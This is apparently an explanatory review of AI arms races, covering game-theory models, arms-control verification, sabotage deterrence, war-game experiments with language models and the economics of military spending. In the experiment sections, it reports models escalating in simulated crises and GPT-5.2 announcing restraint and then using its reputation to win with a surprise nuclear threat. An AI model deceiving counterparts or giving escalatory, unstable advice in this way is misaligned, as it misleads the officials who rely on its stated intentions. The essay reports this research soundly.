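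The trust dilemma also requires both governments to believe in the dangers. A government that is sure it can control its system and keep power in safe hands prefers to race alone, even if its rival would honor an agreement to stop. Katzke and Futerman exclude this case by assuming that states are well informed. They also say that enforcement would probably be unnecessary between rational states, a claim that depends heavily on that assumption.

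### Why a shared catastrophe may not stop the race

The finance researcher David Tan comes to a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two states each decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and works safely with probability π. The winner then gets V and the other state gets nothing. If it fails, both lose D. The payoffs are

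first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

left behind: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Suppose V is 100, I is 10 and π is 60%.

| Cost of a disaster to each state | Deploying first | Being left behind | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −70 | −120 | 50 |
| 600 | −190 | −240 | 50 |

A state deploys once V exceeds 17, but deployment is worth its risks only when V exceeds 217, or 417 with the larger disaster. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. It grows as the disaster gets worse, because more deployments lose value on average and states still go ahead with them.

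A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's is under even greater pressure to go first. If A thinks B's system has only a 50% chance of being safe, its gain from going first rises from 50 to 80 with the smaller disaster and to 110 with the larger one. In this case, a government that fears a catastrophe more has a stronger incentive to race.

Tan's conclusion differs from that of Roussel and colleagues because the two models make different assumptions about whether a state's restraint can lower the risk. Tan assumes the rival will deploy regardless, so a state that waits gives up the prize and faces the same danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, waiting helps because a careful state may still win and its rival may pause as well. If a state that paused alone had no chance of winning, pausing against a racing rival would be worth −0.15C and racing would be worth 0.425 − 0.15C.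 The disaster term would then be the same for both choices, as it is in Tan's equations, so no value of C, however high, would justify pausing alone.

But two states that both pause still avoid the disaster altogether. This can't happen in Tan's model, where someone always deploys. Tan's model describes a race already under way, and he contrasts it with one by three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and cooperation is stable if the disaster would be bad enough. In most of these models, a state with a roughly equal rival should not stop alone if the rival is certain to continue. The models differ on whether that certainty is justified. Whether anyone can still stop the rival matters more here than how bad the disaster would be.

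The models also differ on how governments would react to a serious but survivable AI accident. Roussel and colleagues would expect it to raise governments' estimates of C and make a pause more likely. Tan expects it to change little, or even to speed up a state that blames its rival's carelessness, unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. They could do this by agreeing to share the prize. In the example with the smaller disaster, the state that came second would have to receive 48% of the prize for the winner to deploy only when deployment was worth the risk to both states. A state that expected to win would be reluctant to promise that much.

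### Why states that both want an agreement may not get one

Arms control is rare, even though inspection ought to be enough to resolve a trust dilemma. In 2016, the world spent 2.2% of its output on armed forces. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this rarity mainly to inspection itself. An agreement needs enough inspection to expose cheating, but inspectors who can detect cheating may also see things that make the inspected state easier to attack.

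In the model, state B might arm in secret, and state A wants to know whether it is doing so. Suppose B gives up 2 points for each secret attempt, which has a 10% chance of gaining it 60, so that B gains 4 points on average by trying. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 points to B, and B loses it if A catches the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, since A will soon notice the new weapons. B will comply if cheating carries at least a 40% chance of losing the agreement, so A has to catch at least a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded.

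If satellites and spies can catch enough of B's cheating, the two states can have an agreement without inspectors. If they catch only a fifth of it, A needs inspectors inside B. Suppose that inspectors would catch half but would also learn where B keeps its missiles, and that A could use this knowledge to win a war it would otherwise avoid. B then can't safely admit the inspectors A needs, so both states pay for an arms race that neither wants.

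Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors before 2003, in arms talks between the world wars and in Cold War negotiations. Together, these rivalries account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The trade-off matters for AI because a state can refuse inspection even when it is fully complying. In their account, Iraq had no weapons programme to hide and obstructed inspectors to protect its regime from an American-backed overthrow.

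Detection also has to lead to a response. NIPP (2026), an occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an arms control process alive. If A acted on only half of the violations it found, it would have to find two-thirds of all violations instead of one-third. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, both sides may want a deal and still fail to reach one because each holds out for better terms. But uncertainty can sometimes help. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, says that a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to an agreement.

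### What verification of AI would have to show

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify two properties that make technologies with both civilian and military uses hard to control. The first is that the military version looks like the civilian one, so inspectors have to look more closely. The second is that the technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so a close look reveals more secrets. AI has both properties, so Katzke and Futerman think an agreement to control AI in general would probably fail.

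They are more hopeful about an agreement on superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres, and neither the economy nor the army would depend on a system that did not exist yet. States could also keep their military computers away from the sites they open to inspectors. This is reasonable as long as the project is separate from commercial AI. If superintelligence comes from ordinary commercial models, trained by the same companies on the same chips, inspectors would have to find the dangerous training run among the permitted ones.

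Verifying a pause would involve several tasks. The easiest is finding large data centres, since satellites can see them being built and their electricity use is hard to hide. This reveals only what a rival could learn anyway. Working out what the chips inside are doing is harder, because a data centre running a model for customers may look much like one training a new model. Governments could find chips outside known data centres only by tracking them from the factory onwards. Research into more efficient methods is the hardest to check. A state could keep its promise about data centres while its researchers worked out how to build superintelligence with far fewer chips. Katzke and Futerman accept that this, or training spread over many sites, would make control more difficult.

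The inspection trade-off is probably sharper for AI than for most weapons. An inspector who sees how a model works may be able to copy the method, and the model itself, unlike a tank, can be stolen by making a copy that works as well as the original. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which would report only whether a project kept to its declared limits, without revealing code or classified material. They describe the idea as speculative but increasingly plausible. Both governments would still have to trust the inspecting system, which one of them, or a company in one of their countries, would presumably have built.

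Katzke and Futerman propose combining satellites with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips, so that anyone cheating would have to evade all of them. They consider political will the bigger obstacle. If the dangers are as large as they believe, even a combination that missed a good deal of cheating could sustain a pause.

Good verification could also make the end of a race more dangerous. Tan expects it to calm both sides while neither is close to AGI, because each can see that it has time for safety work. But if the side that is behind learns that its rival is about to succeed, it may deploy an unsafe system at once to avoid losing. This risk applies to agreements that monitor a race without stopping it. Under an agreement to stop well short of AGI, the same information would let states detect a violation while there was still time to respond.

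### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes another way to hold a rival back without an agreement to stop. Under what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might begin with espionage, then covertly interfere with training runs or use cyberattacks to make chips fail more often, and physically attack data centres if those measures failed. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states avoid war because each could destroy the other.

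Sabotage would work by making racing alone less valuable. When C is 1 in the example with equal states, racing against a state that has paused is worth 0.57 and pausing is worth 0.5, so each state has an incentive to cheat. A 13% chance that sabotage would leave the cheating state certain to lose would remove that incentive. The threat doesn't have to be very reliable when the gain from cheating is small, but it would have to be much more reliable against a state that expected to dominate the world.

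Katzke and Futerman also predict that states will attack a rival's project before it succeeds, but they treat this as a reason to fear a race. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that states will want to sabotage rivals in any case, because no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They argue that governments can only make the situation more stable. The measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* include telling rivals in advance how a state would respond to particular actions, improving cyberattacks so that nobody has to bomb a data centre, and keeping large stocks of chips away from rogue states and extremists.

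Several critics doubt that the threat is believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Its author had earlier made the case against the scheme with two colleagues at RAND. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that deterrence requires both clear red lines that rivals can monitor and the will to act when someone crosses them. Sabotage between states has mostly happened in wartime, and destroying a data centre would dramatically escalate the present rivalry.

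Rivals would also have to know when to act. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. If one project in ten were a bid for dominance, and a rival's intelligence service recognised 80% of these but also raised a false alarm about 20% of the others, more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack projects that were not bids for dominance.

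Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that sabotage could give safety research more time, but they expect the arrangement to be temporary because better chips and methods will make dangerous projects easier to carry out. It also works only if governments all believe that going ahead would lead to sabotage or war, and a misjudgement could lead to nuclear escalation. They do not consider this decisive, because an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

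Under the proposal, too much security could also be dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the main AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. A state that guarded its data centres too well would take away its rival's means of stopping it, much as a missile shield takes away a rival's means of retaliation. The rival might therefore attack before the defences were in place.

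## Experiments with people and with language models

Experiments can show whether people behave as the formal models predict. Researchers now also run experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

### An AI race played for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the subject. It paired people online, and each person played a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

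A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% cap, a player who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They expected people under the 90% cap to play more safely than people under the 60% cap, but after the first round both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but found no significant relationship.

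The researchers added the group with the 10% cap after seeing the first results. This group chose unsafe development 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison. But 69% of the group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with the 60% cap, and the difference in unsafe choices is not significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

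The payoffs may explain why the cap mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the cap is 90% and the rival always chooses safe development. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses unsafe development in every round earns 12 on average, but one who does so once wins the whole prize at a 10% risk and earns 99 on average. With a 60% cap, that average rises to 103. Even the smallest lead wins the race, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, so under either cap a player earns more by choosing unsafe development once than by always choosing safe development.

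After their hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest one is that players tended to match a rival's unsafe choice. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move is about 0.61, so an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development would then have a 65% chance. (This figure is for a player who had just chosen safe development and whose position in the race was average.)

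The preregistered type of regression gives a weaker result. Its coefficient is 0.28, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.3, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Each player's choices also influence the other's throughout a race, so neither regression can isolate the effect of a single move.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In the fullest regression, being a step further ahead significantly reduces unsafe choices, but only when both players had just chosen safe development. Combining the regression's coefficients gives a different result for the other cases.

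| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

Players who had just taken a risk were therefore more likely to take another one when they were ahead. The result in the first row also loses significance when the regression leaves out what each player did in the first round. In simpler regressions, where position has the same effect in every case, players who were ahead were slightly, but not significantly, more likely to choose unsafe development.

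The experiment therefore moderately supports the idea that one side's risk-taking spreads to the other, but gives little support to the idea that the side that is behind is the reckless one. It does not test the harder problem of a shared disaster, because one player's setback did not harm the rival, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin both states. The players also could not talk, inspect each other or make an agreement.

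Earlier contest experiments give more support to the idea of the reckless laggard. In the experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner got a larger share of the prize. The effect also varied with people's standing in the contest, their sex and whether they had won before. These results fit the model of Stafford and colleagues, in which a laggard gambles if it dreads losing enough.

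### Fear of attack and the reading of signals

An escalating arms race depends more on fear than on greed, and a laboratory game can separate the two. In *Preemptive Strike* (2013), the psychologists Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi gave pairs of players some money and a button. Pressing the button cost a player a little money, cost the other player much more, and stopped the other from pressing. If nobody pressed, both kept all their money, so the only benefit of attacking was safety from attack. People attacked much more often when the other player also had a button than when the other had none.

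This is a trust dilemma in which some players fail to trust each other. They had no quarrel, no history with each other and nothing to conquer, but they still attacked because they feared being attacked. However, the result depends on a first strike that disarms the victim completely. A state whose rival could still retaliate would have much less reason to strike first.

Survey experiments have tested whether people read restraint as goodwill. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) examined how the American public responded to costly conciliatory signals from Iran. People who needed the least reassurance changed their minds the most, so the signals pushed Americans further apart in their views of Iran.

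If state A makes a concession, doves in state B may see it as proof of good intentions while hawks see it as a trick. Because the outcome depends on which group governs B, a costly signal can fail even if it is the right size to convince a rival that reasons like a single person. The experiments tested concessions by a familiar adversary, so they do not show how people would interpret a missile shield or a pause in AI development.

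*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether the state carries it out. A state that keeps humans in charge as a precaution might therefore make its own threats less believable.

### Arms build-ups in simulated war games

Researchers can easily test language models in situations they could not stage with real governments. The models' choices also matter in their own right if officials use them as advisers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that models could still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans.

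*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation that produced what looked like an arms race. Eight copies of the same language model each ran one of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models could choose among 27 kinds of action, from trade deals to nuclear strikes. The researchers repeated the simulation with five models and three starting scenarios: a neutral one, one that followed an invasion and one that followed a cyberattack.

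Military capacity rose for every model in every starting scenario, even though the models could have disarmed and the simulation rewarded disarmament with benefits such as greater political stability. In their written reasoning, the models seemed to equate military spending with security. Violence was rarer than military buildup. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 never used force, while about 2% of GPT-3.5's actions were violent and another 0.2% were nuclear.

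Rising totals alone do not show the arms-race dynamic that Rivera and colleagues describe, because each country might have armed just as much if its neighbours had disarmed. Showing that countries were matching their rivals would have required varying what the rivals did and measuring the response. Even in the neutral opening, some countries' instructions gave them the goal of changing the world order, which gave the others a reason to arm. All five models are now obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

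### What happened to the restrained player

Payne's newer simulation shows more clearly how models treat restraint. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 crises. In each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced what they would do and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

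Restraint did badly in crises without a deadline. GPT-5.2 usually announced moderate steps and then took them, so its rivals came to predict that it would not retaliate, and they escalated. Its restraint signalled weakness, and its reputation for honesty strengthened that signal. It lost all four of these games against other models, although it had more nuclear weapons than they did.

Restraint was much less of a disadvantage when the rival was restrained too. GPT-5.2's game against itself ran to the 40-turn limit, while Claude's game against itself ended in a win for one side after seven turns. GPT-5.2's losses from restraint therefore depended on its opponent, as A's losses from moving first depend on whether B matches it.

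But when the crisis had a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six games out of eight, partly because its rivals still expected it to hold back. In one game, Claude was close to complete victory a turn before the end. It interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Slantchev's model predicts that a strong state will sometimes gain by looking weak, although it isn't clear that GPT-5.2 planned the deception.

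No model chose any of the eight options ranging from a minimal concession to surrender, however badly it was losing. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of actions. After a player took a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or strike, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

These results come from very few games. The deadlines also came with different crisis stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Some stories included warnings that an opportunity would not come again or that allies would desert a leader who backed down. Every game also ended with a winner, so two players who held back could not both succeed. These rules probably make restraint look worse than it would between two states that mainly want to be left alone.

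A larger, earlier experiment without nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. Payne reports that he and a colleague ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models cooperated often and did very badly among hostile opponents, while Google's Gemini exploited players that cooperated.

### Whether models choose to cooperate

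*GT-HarmBench* tests cooperation more widely, with 1,535 short scenarios based on known AI risks. Fifteen models chose the action with the best combined outcome for both sides 61% of the time. Results for the two dilemmas most relevant here vary greatly between models.

| Model | Cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
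| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% |

In theory, cooperation should be easier in a trust dilemma, where cheating brings no advantage. Gemini 3 Flash fits this prediction well, but GPT-5.2 cooperates more often when cheating would be advantageous. The average cooperation rate of 47% is therefore a poor basis for inferring that a typical model, let alone a typical government, cooperates about half the time in an arms race.

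The models' choices also depend on the story around the payoffs. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the numbers, the models chose the self-interested move in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An AI adviser might recommend restraint when a minister describes the danger of autonomous weapons, but acceleration when an analyst presents the same choice as a table.

In most of these tests, a model faced a copy of itself. When different models met, the share of choices that were best for both sides fell by six percentage points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

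The researchers also tried several ways to encourage cooperation in six of the models. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side, which raised the share of jointly best choices by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. Promises did harm in "chicken", a game in which each side wants to stand firm if the other gives way, but the worst outcome is for both to stand firm. Such collisions rose from 6% of games to 26% when the players could exchange messages and to 38% when they could sign contracts, because a model often stood firm after its rival promised to give way.

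This is the risk that Yoder sees in restraint during bargaining, where it can encourage a rival to demand more.

### Advice on arms control

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight language models for advice on nuclear policy, including in 25 scenarios about whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement. GLM-4.7 advised against cooperating 72% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69%. The most cooperative models, ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-5.2, advised cooperating 59% and 56% of the time. Caution in a crisis did not predict cooperation on arms control. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in crises but advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

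These rates probably exaggerate the models' opposition to agreements, because the only choices were to cooperate or not. In a small follow-up, the researchers added "none of the above" and asked for an alternative. The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions, which is a sensible answer in a trust dilemma.

The advice was also unstable. When the researchers asked a model the same arms control question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 65% of cases. For questions about nuclear crises, the figure was 43%. A government could easily receive different advice by asking the same question again.

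The models' advice also depended on which state they were advising. In otherwise identical crises, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time for North Korea and about 10% of the time for the United States. Some of this could reflect real differences in policy, since the models often took a country's doctrine into account. But states A and B could still consult the same model about the same crisis and receive very different advice. Each might then misjudge the other by assuming that its rival's adviser reasons the way its own does.

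### From volunteers and models to governments

Laboratory experiments usually involve students, and online experiments involve people paid a few pounds to take part. Players in the AI race experiment had two minutes for each decision and could win a £2 prize. Governments take months to decide, consult officials with conflicting interests, know their rivals' history and answer to voters. The experiments can show that people may match a rival's risk or attack out of fear even without hatred or ideology, but not how strong these tendencies would be when ministers risk losing a city.

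Survey respondents are more directly relevant in one respect, because they are also voters. If the public sees a rival's restraint as a trick, a leader who reciprocates may lose votes at the next election, whatever the leader believes. But respondents have no access to intelligence and bear no responsibility for being wrong.

Experiments with language models have a different problem, because the models were trained on text that includes the theory. Payne finds that they reason much as Jervis and other strategists would expect, and he treats this partly as support for those strategists. The support is weak if the models learned the reasoning from the strategists' own books. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models in their simulation may have escalated because they learned from scholarship that says more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down.

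The best check would be to give officials and models the same scenarios. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their models' answers, and they recommend collecting some from experts. Payne describes an earlier study in which Lamparth and colleagues made this comparison for a US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts and were very sensitive to small changes in the scenario.

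## Statistical studies of military spending, growth and rivals' responses

Economists have used decades of data on military budgets to study whether a state that arms has slower economic growth and whether its rivals arm in response.

### Whether arms slow growth

When the Cold War ended, many commentators expected a "peace dividend", meaning faster growth as governments moved money from arms to better uses, but there is little sign of it. Ilzetzki (2025), in *Guns and Growth*, points out that American military spending fell from 8% of output in the 1960s to less than 4% before Russia invaded Ukraine, while annual growth fell from about 4% to below 3%. In the European Union, military spending fell from 5% of output to below 1.5%, and growth halved. Too much else changed to conclude that disarmament slows growth, but if military spending was a heavy drag on the economy, other changes must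 have offset the benefit of cutting it.

Studies comparing many countries disagree on whether military spending is related to growth. Ilzetzki describes two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The one from 2012 finds that countries with more military spending grow faster, but the one from 2019, which uses an updated sample, finds no relationship. A 2020 study by Dunne and Smith finds no relationship between military spending and either growth or investment.

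In *How Does Defense Spending Affect Economic Growth?*, a review for RAND, Rooney, Johnson and Priebe criticise the methods used in this research. Specialists in defence economics often leave out taxes and interest rates, so a study may attribute to military spending the harm done by a tax rise in the same year. They also tend to assume that spending affects growth, though a growing economy may instead let a government spend more.

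Macroeconomists have made more progress by studying military budgets that changed because of events abroad. They report a multiplier, the change in total output for each extra dollar of government spending. Because arms count as output, a multiplier of 1 means that the rest of the economy's output is unchanged. If a state with an output of 100 spends 3 more on arms and the multiplier is 0.6, total output rises by 1.8 and output of everything other than arms falls by 1.2.

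Rooney and colleagues put the multiplier for American defence spending between 0.6 and 1.2, with newer studies towards the lower end. A comparison of American states gives 1.5, according to Ilzetzki, but it leaves out the effects of taxes and higher interest rates. Taxpayers across the country pay for a contract that goes to one state, and the central bank can't raise interest rates in that state alone.

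If A lost only 40 cents of other output for each dollar of security spending, and the loss fell on consumption and investment alike, its 7% gap in the compound-growth example would shrink to less than 1%. But the multiplier would have to hold for 20 years, and it probably wouldn't. Multipliers cover only a few years, and some of the extra output may come from idle workers and factories, which a state can put to use only once. Sheremirov and Spirovska find that military multipliers are especially large in recessions, which fits this explanation, although Ilzetzki reports that other studies disagree.

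The widest recent comparison of periods with and without military booms is in the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026*. In a typical boom, defence spending rises by 2.7% of output over two and a half years. After peacetime booms, output was more than 3% higher than in periods without a boom, and private investment rose.

Those figures probably overstate the economic benefit of arms spending, because the IMF also finds that governments arm more after years of good growth. To try to remove this effect, Balima, Bebee and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5 classify the causes of 116 peacetime booms, checked its answers by hand, and kept the 59 with foreign causes and no domestic ones (*Defense Spending*, technical annex). For these booms, they estimate a multiplier of about 1, with a wide margin of error.

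Governments do not seem to pay for arms mainly by cutting investment, at least in the first few years. Higher military spending typically slows growth only slightly in the short term, and may not slow it at all.

### Who pays, and when

Estimates of the effect on growth may be misleading if they cover only the first few years. Governments often borrow the money, so a study that stops after three years includes most of the stimulus but little of the interest and repayment. In a typical military spending boom, according to the IMF, borrowing covers about two-thirds of the increase, and public debt rises by about 7% of output within three years, or 14% in wartime. At 3% interest, a debt of 7% of output costs about 0.2% of output a year until the government repays it.

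Borrowing can also displace private investment. The IMF examined 4.6 million firms in 41 countries and found that when public debt rose during a boom, firms' investment depended more on their own cash, a sign that loans had become harder to get. Rooney and colleagues warn that the United States could afford large military budgets during the Cold War partly because its public debt was lower then.

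Financing a build-up with taxes avoids the debt, but Ilzetzki expects it to add less to output than borrowing would, and possibly to reduce output. A government that taxes consumption to protect investment may therefore weaken the economy in the short run.

The remaining choice is to cut other spending. The IMF finds that when governments relied mainly on cuts, their non-military spending fell by more than 20% in real terms within three years, and about half of the cuts fell on health, education and social protection. If a state cuts education to pay for arms, the effect on growth may not appear for decades.

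*Guns, Butter, and Growth* (Carter, Ondercin and Palmer, 2020) examines how military spending, social spending, growth, taxes, debt and the money supply interacted in the United States between 1947 and 2007. Its method predicts each of these six quantities from the past values of all six, so it can trace how an increase in military spending affects the rest of the budget. The paper finds that the effect on growth varies over time and is not proportional to the spending. It also finds that whether social programmes suffer depends on how much leaders care about protecting them, avoiding debt and keeping taxes low.

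Countries differ in the same way. *Guns and butter*, by Marzian and Trebesch, covers 114 military booms in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022. Governments mostly borrowed for wars but used a more even mix of debt and taxes for smaller peacetime build-ups. *In Defence of Social Security Against National Security*, by Levy and Elveren (2025), reviews dozens of studies of whether military spending displaces health and education spending and finds no consistent answer. Their own model treats military spending as a predator and civilian spending as its prey. It fits the American budget from 1960 to 2019, with military spending harming civilian spending more than the reverse. But because the model assumes that military spending grows at the expense of civilian spending, it is not a neutral test of whether the two compete.

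### Research, stockpiles and imports

The effect of military spending on growth depends at least as much on what a government buys as on how it pays. Poland raised military spending from 2.2% of output in 2021 to an estimated 4.5% in 2025, and imports made up about 80% of its equipment spending. The IMF judges that the direct effect on Polish growth was modest because much of the money went to factories in South Korea and the United States. Furceri, Juarros and colleagues likewise find in *Macroeconomic Impacts of EU Defense Spending* (2026) that some of the benefit of European defence spending goes to other countries.

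The case that military spending pays for itself is strongest for research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) find that when a government funds 10% more research in an industry, private firms in that industry increase their own research by 5% to 6%. This is surprising, because the government and the firms compete for the same scientists. They used data on industries in rich countries and on French firms. They relied on changes in defence research because governments seldom base those changes on an industry's prospects.

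Strain (2025), in *The Economic Benefits of a Strong US Military*, applies the result to the American aerospace industry. In 2002, $3 billion of government research led to an estimated $1.9 billion of extra private research. Strain adds that the gains in productivity and growth are modest. Ilzetzki estimates that a temporary increase in military spending of 1% of output could raise long-run productivity by 0.25%, through research and the experience firms gain in production.

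State A can take only limited comfort from this, for two reasons. The estimates compare government research with no government research, not with civilian research such as work on cancer, so civilian research might do as much or more for growth. Moretti and colleagues also find that private research rises in the same industry in other countries, so some of the benefit could go to A's rivals.

The comparison with other uses is less favourable for military spending as a whole. Rooney and colleagues find that infrastructure has a long-run multiplier above 1.5. If the estimates are comparable, moving $100 billion from infrastructure to defence would cost at least $30 billion of output in the long run, and $90 billion at the low end of the defence range. (In the short run defence does better, because roads and dams take years to plan.)

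### The problem of threatened states

Threatened states tend to spend more on arms, and the threat itself affects growth. Suppose safe countries spend 2% of output on arms and grow at 3% a year, while threatened countries spend 6% and grow at 2%. If the threat alone would have cut growth by 1.5 points, for example by scaring off investors, then the extra arms spending raised growth by half a point, even though a simple comparison would suggest that it lowered growth by 1 point.

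Aizenman (2003), in *Military Expenditure, Threats, and Growth*, finds that growth generally falls as military spending rises, but that spending in the presence of threats increases growth. *"Guns or Butter?" Revisited* finds that the negative relationship is robust only for countries that spend relatively little on arms. One possible explanation is that these countries are mostly safe, so more arms add little security.

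War further complicates estimates of how military spending affects growth. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) reports that output falls by about 3% when fighting breaks out in a country, and by about 7% within five years. If a country arms because it expects a war, a study that doesn't account for this will attribute the war's damage to military spending. But excluding all wartime cases leaves out most of what arms are for. Researchers also cannot observe how much output a country would have lost in a war that its arms prevented.

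### The Soviet burden

The Soviet Union is the extreme case, a superpower that spent heavily on arms for decades and then collapsed. Even the share of output it spent on defence is disputed. The official budget put it at 2% or 3%, which few people abroad believed. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated 6% to 8% until 1976, when it raised its estimate to 11% to 13%, and its estimates for the 1980s reached 15% to 17%. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted to spending about 77 billion roubles, almost four times the figure it had been publishing. Some critics of the CIA, and some Soviet officials in the last years of the union, put the share at 20% to 25%.

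Estimates of the share of Soviet output spent on arms differ because Soviet prices were a poor guide to real costs and the size of the whole economy was uncertain. For example, arms spending of 105 would be 15% of an output of 700 but 21% of an output of 500. The CIA raised its estimate in 1976 mainly because it learned that Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had thought. The change implied a less efficient arms industry more than a larger army.

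It is also unclear how much of the Soviet decline the military burden explains. Soviet growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1950s to about 2% in the early 1980s. If the military share of output had been 6%, roughly the American level, instead of 15%, and all the savings had gone into investment, investment would have risen from about 30% of output to about 39%. If growth is proportional to investment, it would have been 2.6% instead of 2%. Even under these generous assumptions, the gain is less than a fifth of the lost growth. The military share also rose much more slowly than growth fell, so it explains the slowdown poorly by itself.

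William Easterly and Stanley Fischer came to a similar view in the 1990s. They found that military spending contributed modestly to the Soviet economic decline, and put more weight on the falling returns to investment. The argument for a larger role is that the armed forces took the best engineers, machines and materials, a loss that military spending's share of output does not measure. Levy and Elveren cite a study of 1951 to 1980 in which military spending hurt housing and consumer goods but left education and health care largely intact. Heavy military spending may therefore have made Soviet citizens poorer without slowing growth much. The popular claim that the American Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, bankrupted the Soviet Union concerns only the country's final years.

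### Richardson's equation

Statistical work on whether rivals match each other's arms begins with Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who wrote between the world wars. In his model, a state arms faster when its rival has more arms and when it has a grievance, and slower when its own arms are already a burden:

change in A's arms = k × (B's arms) − a × (A's arms) + g

Here k measures how strongly A reacts to B, a measures how much A's own burden restrains it, and g measures A's grievance. B has an equation of the same form. Richardson described the result as what would happen if people did not stop to think.

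If k is 0.2, a is 0.4 and g is 2 for both states, their arms settle at 10 each. If k rises to 0.3, they settle at 20 each. If k is greater than a, the arms never stop growing, as in Jervis's example where a state needs more than a dollar of defence to counter each dollar of offence.

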